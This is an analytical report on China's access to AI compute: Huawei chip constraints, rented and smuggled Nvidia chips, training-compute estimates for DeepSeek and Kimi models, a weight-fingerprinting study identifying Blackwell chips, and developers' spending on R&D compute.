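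Manufacturing equipment is the oldest constraint. The finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one Dutch company makes and China cannot buy. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, uses an older type of machine and has to expose the same layer of a chip several times to print fine details. This slows production and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

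Yield, the share of finished dies that work, is a related problem. Defects are scattered across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Huawei's 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working ones from SMIC, accepting that each chip would be slower.

HBM is the tightest limit for now. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026, and that even a large Ascend programme would need at most 20,000 of them. By contrast, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was devoting only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Chinese companies had covered the shortfall by stockpiling more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US restricted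 their sale in December 2024. The stockpile was enough for one or two million Ascends, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

More Chinese HBM would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, though, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provide would raise its output to about 11% of Nvidia's.

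These comparisons use rated speeds, which probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform against Nvidia's. Huawei's software is less mature, and Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. However, Huawei is good at linking many chips together. A system it began selling in 2025 joins 384 of them in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

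### Chips rented in other countries

Estimates of rented compute vary the most. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because the low and high figures measure different things.

The upper figure, 9 million H100-equivalents, is the amount of compute available to rent anywhere in the world. King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and then removing the compute that leading US developers use leaves about 11 million. Further adjustments for smaller buyers bring the total to 9 million. Chinese companies could reach that figure only by renting every available chip in the world.

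The lower figure is the sum of rentals that journalists have reported. It excludes any deal that stayed private, but King considers it much closer to the truth. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, at about a million. ChinaTalk added up known projects, the largest and most uncertain being a cluster for ByteDance at an Oracle data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is a guess. Cloud companies could settle the question from their customer records, but when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones, none would give a figure.

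ByteDance has rented B200s in Norway. It could not legally import chips of that generation into China. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reportedly rented B300s, but it denies this. The report is too uncertain to use as evidence of how much compute Moonshot has. Renting such chips was generally legal until the US tightened its rules in November 2026, so a rental is not in itself evidence of smuggling.

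ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. These delays matter much less if the whole run happens in one foreign data centre, since the engineers in China only need to send instructions and receive results. Much of the rented compute may be spread across many small contracts, which would be a more serious limitation.

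### Restricted chips that reach China

Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 starts from a list of alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000. Two of the cases account for almost 90% of that total.

In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but explicitly identifies only $510 million worth as having arrived there. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centres found about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips, mostly Blackwells, would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown where they went, and Epoch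 AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling from the known cases by assuming what share of smuggling is discovered. Its central assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and gives about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

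Other estimates offer only limited confirmation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the method behind it. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 when the Supermicro indictment became public.

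### The mismatch in the trade statistics

Customs records can point to chip smuggling even when no one is caught. Nanos and colleagues point out that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. They consider this discrepancy the most visible public sign of large-scale smuggling, and claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

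Most of the mismatch has an innocent cause, which they explain themselves. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country to which it ships them. If a Taiwanese factory sends a server to Malaysia and a dealer there sells it to a Chinese company, China counts an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia. This also happens with legal goods, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The ratio of 75 mainly reflects how few servers Taiwan ships directly to China.

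Prices are better evidence. In 2026 the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, higher than the average for servers going to the US. Ordinary servers cost far less. A typical AI server has eight chips, and eight B300s would cost about $320,000 at Epoch AI's estimate of $40,000 each, not counting the rest of the machine. Smuggled servers could also plausibly appear in Chinese records, because selling these chips inside China is not illegal, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than from American investigators.

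Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of it could be legal, since the same records might include servers containing licensed H200s, and Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in a single quarter are large enough to make up a meaningful share of the total. But an H200 server would usually cost less than $400,000, so the prices suggest that many of the machines contained Blackwells.

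The $11 billion also allows a rough check of the 1.5-gigawatt claim. At $400,000 per server, it would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips at eight per server. A B300 needs about 2 kilowatts with cooling and other overheads, so these chips would draw about 0.44 gigawatts. Public trade data for 2026 can thus account for less than a third of the claimed total. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes missing from these figures, such as re-exports from the US, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. For those, they rely on private data that outsiders cannot check.

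Even if the 1.5 gigawatts is correct, the computing power it represents depends on the mix of chips. It would be 1.1 million chips if they were all H100s, or about 750,000 if they were all B300s, which would have the computing power of 1.7 million H100s. The higher figure is slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, but that range stops at the end of 2025, and the average price of these servers jumped the next year.

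## Disclosures and forensic evidence on individual training runs

Some Chinese developers have published details of their training runs or released their models' parameters, which provides more direct evidence than chip counts. The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. DeepSeek reported training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800s for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours.

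### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

Outsiders can check these numbers against each other. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while 2.8 million chip-hours at the H800's peak 16-bit speed would allow about 10^25. The run therefore achieved about 33% of peak, near the bottom of the range Epoch AI considers typical. On 2,048 chips, it would have taken 57 days.

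The utilization estimate depends on the number format. According to techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek trains its models in 8-bit precision, at which an H800 is twice as fast. If all of V3's arithmetic had been 8-bit, utilization would have been only about 17%. DeepSeek used 8-bit for part of the work, so the real figure is somewhere in between.

The check makes DeepSeek's numbers credible but doesn't prove them. Anyone can count the parameters of the published model, but DeepSeek is the only source for the token count and the chip-hours. Sceptics mostly suspected that DeepSeek was hiding chips. If it had used twice as many chip-hours as it reported, utilization would have been half as high, which would be poor but not impossible. If it had also used twice as many tokens, utilization would be the same as the reported numbers imply.

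Press instead worked from the model's internal dimensions and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours. The match is weaker than it looks because Press counts operations differently. The predicted 2.9 × 10^24 operations would be about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP in the units used here, well above the result of the simple formula.

DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million is what renting 2,048 chips for the length of the training run would cost at $2 per chip-hour. It doesn't cover salaries, earlier experiments or buying the chips, which would have cost about $51 million at $25,000 each. The figure also depends heavily on the assumed rental price. Press assumed $10,000 per chip per year and got $2.9 million for a run of nearly the same length.

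The $5.6 million figure described V3, but it became famous after DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and that timing encouraged people to misread it. Days later, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in one day, according to CSIS. Many people took the figure to be the full cost of developing R1 and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres.

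A fairer comparison would be with the rental cost of an American model's final run. SemiAnalysis has put GPT-4's run at about 25,000 A100s in one account and about 20,000 in a later one, both for 90 to 100 days. That is 43 million to 60 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $1 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $43 million to $60 million, about 8 to 11 times the figure for V3.

### R1 and o1

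R1 was DeepSeek's response to o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1 took 4 × 10^25, ten times as much. It also warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

The R1 estimate is fairly reliable because R1 is V3 with further training, and DeepSeek published the main figures for V3. Pretraining accounts for about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of the total. That leaves 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP for all later training, though rounding makes this remainder very approximate.

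Epoch AI calls its o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and that the later training took relatively little compute. The tenfold ratio therefore mostly compares the pretraining of V3 with that of GPT-4o, and is little evidence of how much RL either company did. Epoch AI's most speculative estimates have a margin of about a factor of 31 either way. If that margin applies here, o1 could even have taken less compute than R1. It's reasonable to think that R1 took several times less, but the exact ratio of ten is not reliable.

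### The largest recent runs

DeepSeek released two versions of its next major model in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives both inputs to the formula for each version. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, out of 1.6 trillion total, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens.

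- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro thus used about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, but less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. V4-Flash used less than V3.

These are minimum figures because they leave out everything after pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for several fields, including mathematics and coding, partly with RL, and then trained a single model to reproduce all the specialists' abilities. The formula also ignores the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, which use a larger share of the compute as texts get longer.

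Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is larger, with 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't give the number of training tokens or chips. If Moonshot used 14.8 to 33 trillion tokens, the amounts DeepSeek used for V3 and V4-Pro, pretraining K3 took 0.9 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

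The compute behind the leading American models is harder to estimate because their developers keep the parameters private, so outsiders can't count them. The largest estimate quoted so far is for xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 47 times V4-Pro's pretraining compute and 22 to 50 times K3's. However, Epoch AI thinks Grok-3 and its successor were probably inefficient for their size, so the ratio between the two countries' biggest runs is a poor guide to how much compute their best models required. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the US-China gap in training compute across leading models had grown, though not dramatically.

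Press's illustrative calculation for models in the class of GPT-5 and Claude 4 gives between 4 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, converted to the units used here. It uses assumed model dimensions and a rule of thumb for the number of tokens, so it shows what a plausible run would look like and shouldn't count as evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic did.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) collects estimates and rumours about the size of 2026 models. From a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor, scaling01 infers that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each have about 1.5 trillion parameters. The post gives about 3 trillion each for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and mentions a rumour of 10 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos.

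Estimating training compute from these sizes requires assumptions about active parameters and training data. If the rumoured size of Mythos is right, the same share of its parameters is active as in K3, and Anthropic used 33 trillion tokens, then pretraining would have taken about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.6 times as much as K3 on the same number of tokens. This is a guess based on a rumour, and American developers could well have used far more data.

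| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek's disclosure |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Epoch AI's estimate, largely from disclosures |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | at least 2.5 × 10^24 | DeepSeek's disclosure of parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | at least 9.7 × 10^24 | DeepSeek's disclosure of parameters and tokens |
| Kimi K3 | 0.9–2.1 × 10^25 | Disclosed parameters, assumed tokens |
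| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| o1 | 4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's speculative estimate |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |

Developers often disclose even less about their chips than about their data. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an analysis by Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, found no public information about the training chips for more than 40% of the models it covered.

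### How published weights reveal a chip

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found a way to identify chips without the developer's help. DePue's Unemployment Labs study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, uses only a model's published weights (its parameters).

Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same values. A GPU does this quickly by splitting the work among hundreds of thousands of threads, which run in parallel and are assigned positions in rotation. With four threads, the first fills positions 1, 5 and 9, but with five, it fills positions 1, 6 and 11. Changing the number of threads therefore puts the same numbers in different places.

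The number of threads depends on the chip. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that a large enough job uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores. Three groups of Nvidia chips matter here:

| Chips | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

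The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips that Nvidia combines with its own general-purpose processor.

Training then changes most of the weights, but those for tokens that never appeared in the training text stay almost exactly as they were. The rest keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values, which can be detected across a very large number of weights.

Unemployment Labs tried different seeds and thread counts for each model and picked the combination that best reproduced the surviving pattern. It then tested that combination on weights it had left out of the search. For V4-Flash and Kimi K3, it also generated the starting values on real Blackwell chips and confirmed the match.

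Some of the roughly 6 trillion possible combinations will look like matches by chance. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models it identifies as Blackwell is between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. Chance is not a plausible explanation for these results, so if an identification is wrong, some other process must have produced the same pattern.

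The study identifies one such alternative, AMD's MI300X, which the US also restricts. It can produce the same patterns if its operator limits it to 148 or 152 processing units. AMD and Nvidia chips sometimes give slightly different results for one step of the calculation. Among 377 values in V4-Flash where the two would differ, 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. The test couldn't rule out AMD for the other five models, but to use it, a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious reason.

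The method also agrees with the developer's public statement in all 24 cases where there is one. This supports the method, although one that was wrong one time in ten would still match all 24 about 8% of the time. One of the most useful tests is Nemotron-3 Ultra, Nvidia's own model. Nvidia says it used GB200s for one phase of training, and the model shows the same 152-core pattern as Kimi K3.

### The change from Hopper to Blackwell

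Four Chinese developers changed from Hopper to Blackwell patterns during 2026.

| Developer | Last main model matching Hopper | First models matching Blackwell | Estimated Blackwell chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| | | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
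| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The sixth Blackwell model is Kimi K3.1-Pro, from November. It has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more training, so the six models could come from only five large runs.

The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all still matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. Meituan reports training its LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips rather than GPUs, and the study found no Nvidia pattern in it. The H800, which Nvidia made for China, and the H100, which the US never allowed Nvidia to sell there, both produce a Hopper match, so these results don't show how the developers got their chips.

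The findings fit earlier allegations about DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand Blackwells. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised the allegation that companies installed the chips in data centres abroad, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. That account relied on unnamed sources. The fingerprint supports the claim about the type of chip but can't confirm the route.

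The US government alleged that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented them from foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, not the B300 that Moonshot reportedly rented but denied renting. The mismatch may mean little, since people often use the names loosely. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, contains a small part that matches the B200 or B300, added to weights from the Hopper period. Together, the two models suggest that Moonshot had access to more than one kind of Blackwell system.

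### What the fingerprint does not settle

The pattern identifies the chips that created the starting values, which takes far less time than training. Moonshot could have created K3's starting values on Blackwells and then trained the model on other chips or a mixture. The simplest explanation is that a developer starts a run on the cluster where it will continue, so Unemployment Labs treats its findings as support for training on Blackwells, but not as proof. Owen points out that some press coverage omitted this distinction.

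The weights also don't show where the chips were or how the developer got access to them. A rented GB300 in Malaysia leaves the same pattern as a smuggled one in Beijing, so a Blackwell match alone doesn't show that anyone broke export rules.

The chip counts are much less certain than the chip types because they don't come from the fingerprints. Unemployment Labs calculated them from each model's active parameters and training tokens, assuming 35% utilization and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. For V3, this method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed, which supports the assumptions at least for that model. For K3, the estimate implies about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit speed, which would mean about 20 trillion tokens. But the full range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips is wide.

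The study also estimates that the largest cluster cost $150 million to $200 million, based on a price of about $70,000 per installed chip derived from a press report on a ByteDance project in Malaysia. Its claim that the developers probably spent billions of dollars in total on export-controlled chips goes well beyond what can be inferred from the weights.

### The number of chips one run needs

Despite these uncertainties, the estimates agree on the order of magnitude. If Moonshot used Blackwells only for the starting values and did all of K3's training on H800s, it would have needed about 2.3 times as many chips, or roughly 4,500 to 6,800. The study's upper limit for K3 is 8,000 Blackwells.

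A Korean model provides a comparison that doesn't depend on Chinese disclosures or fingerprints. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than V3. The Korean developers planned pretraining around 512 B200s for about 70 days. At 35% utilization, that would allow about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three-quarters of V3's total.

These numbers are small compared with the leading companies' chip stocks. V4-Pro's estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells are about 6–7% of the 35,000 B300-equivalents that Pilz and Khan project DeepSeek will have at the end of 2026. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat V3's pretraining in less than a day and K3's in about three and a half days.

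K3 was competitive when Moonshot AI released it. The company reported that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models in its tests. A single training run at that level needs thousands of advanced chips, not hundreds of thousands, for a few months, provided the developer has already done the experiments that show it what to train. Export controls are therefore unlikely to prevent a Chinese developer from training such a model if it can still get a few thousand Blackwells through smuggling or rental.

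## Company accounts and executives' statements on how compute is spent

A training run like Kimi K3's needs a few thousand chips, yet OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. American runs can be much bigger, which explains part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. But even a run of that size uses only a small part of a large developer's compute. The rest goes to the research that leads up to the final run and to serving customers.

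### What developers do with the rest

Before a final training run, a developer has to choose the model's design, data and training method. Researchers try ideas on small models, then retest the promising ones at several larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Companies also train some models they never release.

Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to problems, to train the next model. Like RL, this is largely inference. For this reason, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argued in 2025 that the US should stop selling China the H20, a chip that is strong at inference.

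Serving customers also takes a large share. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on R&D compute, which covers experiments, synthetic data and training. Inference was therefore about 26% of the total. The estimate excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that in the next few years a leading developer will use about 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for synthetic data, and about 20% each for training runs and outside customers. These figures are a forecast by people who expect AI to automate AI research, so they aren't evidence of what companies do now.

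### The share that goes to final runs

The best evidence on actual spending comes from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending in their filings. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those totals with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models, and added Epoch AI's earlier figures for OpenAI.

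| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The companies did not disclose the cost of each run, so Denain and Wu calculated it for most models from training compute:

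**cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The cost estimates use the H800's 16-bit speed for every model except one that MiniMax trained in 8-bit. They assume 15–35% utilization during pretraining and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take 3.7 million chip-hours and cost $7.4 million. The cost would rise to about $18.5 million at 15% utilization and $3 per chip-hour, and fall to about $4 million at 35% and $1.50. These two assumptions alone can therefore change the result almost fivefold.

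To turn such ranges into a margin of error, Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values, applying the same utilization and price to all the models in each run. Drawing separate values for each model would have let high and low errors partly cancel out, making the totals look more certain than they are.

The cost of RL is harder to estimate. The study's main text assumes utilization of 5–20% for RL, while its appendix gives 1–10%. The midpoints of those ranges differ by a factor of two or three, so the estimated cost of the same RL run would too. The effect on the totals is probably small as long as pretraining makes up most of them, but it would be larger for models trained mainly with RL.

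Companies pay for a model's development before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in a 12-month window that began one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its releases from January to December 2025. The one-quarter lag is a rough guess. If a company's spending triples every year, moving the spending window by a quarter changes total spending by about 30%, which also changes the share spent on final training runs.

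The OpenAI figure rests on weaker documents than the other two. It comes from papers that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, so the $1 billion was only one year's share of the research cost. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. If the true period was three years, R&D compute cost $6 billion in total, and final runs made up 8% of it.

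GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of OpenAI's final training runs. That run would cost $130 million (3% of R&D compute spending) if chips, days and price were all at the low end of Epoch AI's ranges, and $1.2 billion (24%) if all three were at the high end. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the plausible range is narrower. Even at the high end, final runs would be a minority of the spending.

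### Whether followers spend their compute differently

A developer that is behind should be able to spend a larger share of its compute on final training runs, because it can skip directions that the leader has already tried and abandoned. It can read papers, hear rumours, study the leader's models or train on their outputs, and even knowing that something is possible saves effort.

MiniMax's 22.6% fits this idea, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't fit it very well. MiniMax's share, though, depends heavily on a video-generation model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run compute. The estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

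Denain and Wu point out that this correction goes too far, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the R&D compute, final runs would make up about 18% of the R&D compute for the other models. Z.ai's share for final runs could instead be too high, because its filing reports only compute bought from outside suppliers and leaves out any research on its own hardware.

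A small budget could also produce a high share without any learning from rivals. A model has to reach a certain size before anyone will use it, and training one that large takes up more of a $141 million budget than of a $5 billion one. Both Chinese companies are followers with small budgets, so their accounts can't separate the two explanations. It would help to have figures for a small company at the frontier or for a follower with a huge budget, as Meta might once have been.

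The small share of R&D compute that goes to final training runs explains why a developer would want so many chips. All three companies spent most of it on other work, even though OpenAI's budget was 23 to 35 times as large as the others'.

### How many experiments a larger budget buys

Suppose a US developer has $1 billion for R&D compute, a Chinese developer has $100 million, and both pay the same price per operation. If they do final runs of equal size, the US developer's advantage in everything else is larger than 10 to 1:

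| Cost of each final run | Left for the US developer | Left for the Chinese developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $990 million | $90 million | 11 |
| $25 million | $975 million | $75 million | 13 |
| $50 million | $950 million | $50 million | 19 |
| $80 million | $920 million | $20 million | 46 |

If an experiment costs $1 million, the American developer can afford 990 experiments in the first row and the Chinese developer 90. In the last row, they can afford 920 and 20. A Chinese developer can thus match the size of an American final run, but the more of its budget that run uses, the less it can find out beforehand about what to train.

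The real accounts give similar results. If OpenAI had spent only as much on final runs in 2024 as Z.ai did in its period, it would have had about 26 times as much left for other R&D as Z.ai had. Against MiniMax the ratio would be about 46. By Parrack's reasoning, a 26-fold advantage wouldn't make research 26 times as fast. But a larger budget allows bigger experiments, which show whether an idea still works near full scale. A developer with $20 million left can't run such an experiment for a model that costs $80 million to train.

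### Spending since 2025

US stock-market filings have started to provide more recent figures, including Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports this expense for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, about 23 times what Anthropic spent in all of 2023.

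These totals include the cost of serving customers, so comparing them directly with Z.ai's or MiniMax's R&D compute would exaggerate the gap. Epoch AI's breakdown, based on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported profit margin, and the underlying accounts were projections made in December. On these numbers, Anthropic's R&D compute budget was 19 times Z.ai's and 29 times MiniMax's, although the periods overlap only partly.

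If R&D still accounted for 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on it in three months. Z.ai spent $216 million in a year. Z.ai's budget has probably grown since then, but it would have had to grow enormously to keep the ratio between the two companies' spending where it was in 2025.

OpenAI's accounts are less open because it filed for its IPO confidentially (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Press reports of its audited results, including Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), put its total spending in 2025 at $34 billion. About $19 billion went to R&D, according to 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). That figure includes salaries, so it doesn't measure R&D compute, for which Epoch AI gave a projected figure of $9 billion for the year.

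Some of the next few years' spending is already committed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in compute commitments in the filing. The smaller Chinese developers could hardly make commitments that large, even with unrestricted access to chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, which is about 176 times what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year.

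### Liang Wenfeng on chips and money

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on shipments of advanced chips were his company's problem, and that money never had been. IFP quotes the remark to support tighter export controls.

Liang seems to have changed his mind about money by May 2026, when he spoke to investors for almost four hours while DeepSeek was raising 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). A transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm it, according to Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026), but an institutional investor in the company told 李 and 温 that it was genuine (*梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, 2026). The general argument is more reliable than the details, since 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that speech-recognition software produced the text and that names and numbers may be wrong.

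In the transcript, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the world's largest even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. He says the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. He says training a model of that size would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting chips for research.

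The figure of 800 billion active parameters is Liang's belief about his competitors, who don't publish such figures. The chip numbers are consistent with it. Fifty thousand chips as fast as a B300, running for 90 days in 16-bit at 40% utilization, would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 800 billion active parameters on 73 trillion tokens, a little over twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The ratio of four Huawei chips to one GB300 is also about right if Huawei's 950 is half as fast as an H100.

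The claim about cost is harder to accept. At about $70,000 per installed chip, the price Unemployment Labs used, 50,000 GB300s would cost $3.5 billion, or half of what DeepSeek was raising. Renting them for three months should cost far less. Liang may have been including the cost of preliminary experiments. He also said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to use such a model even if it could put the resources together, which suggests that serving it was part of the problem.

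The transcript's figure for DeepSeek's own stock, about 20,000 H100-class chips, is also doubtful. It is lower than SemiAnalysis's estimate of 28,000 H100-equivalents for DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, in early 2025, and a quarter of the 80,000 that Pilz and Khan project for the end of 2026. Liang reportedly described the gap with the leading American companies as one order of magnitude, or about tenfold, but OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 85 times DeepSeek's 20,000. He may have left out rented chips or High-Flyer's share, or the software may have transcribed the number incorrectly.

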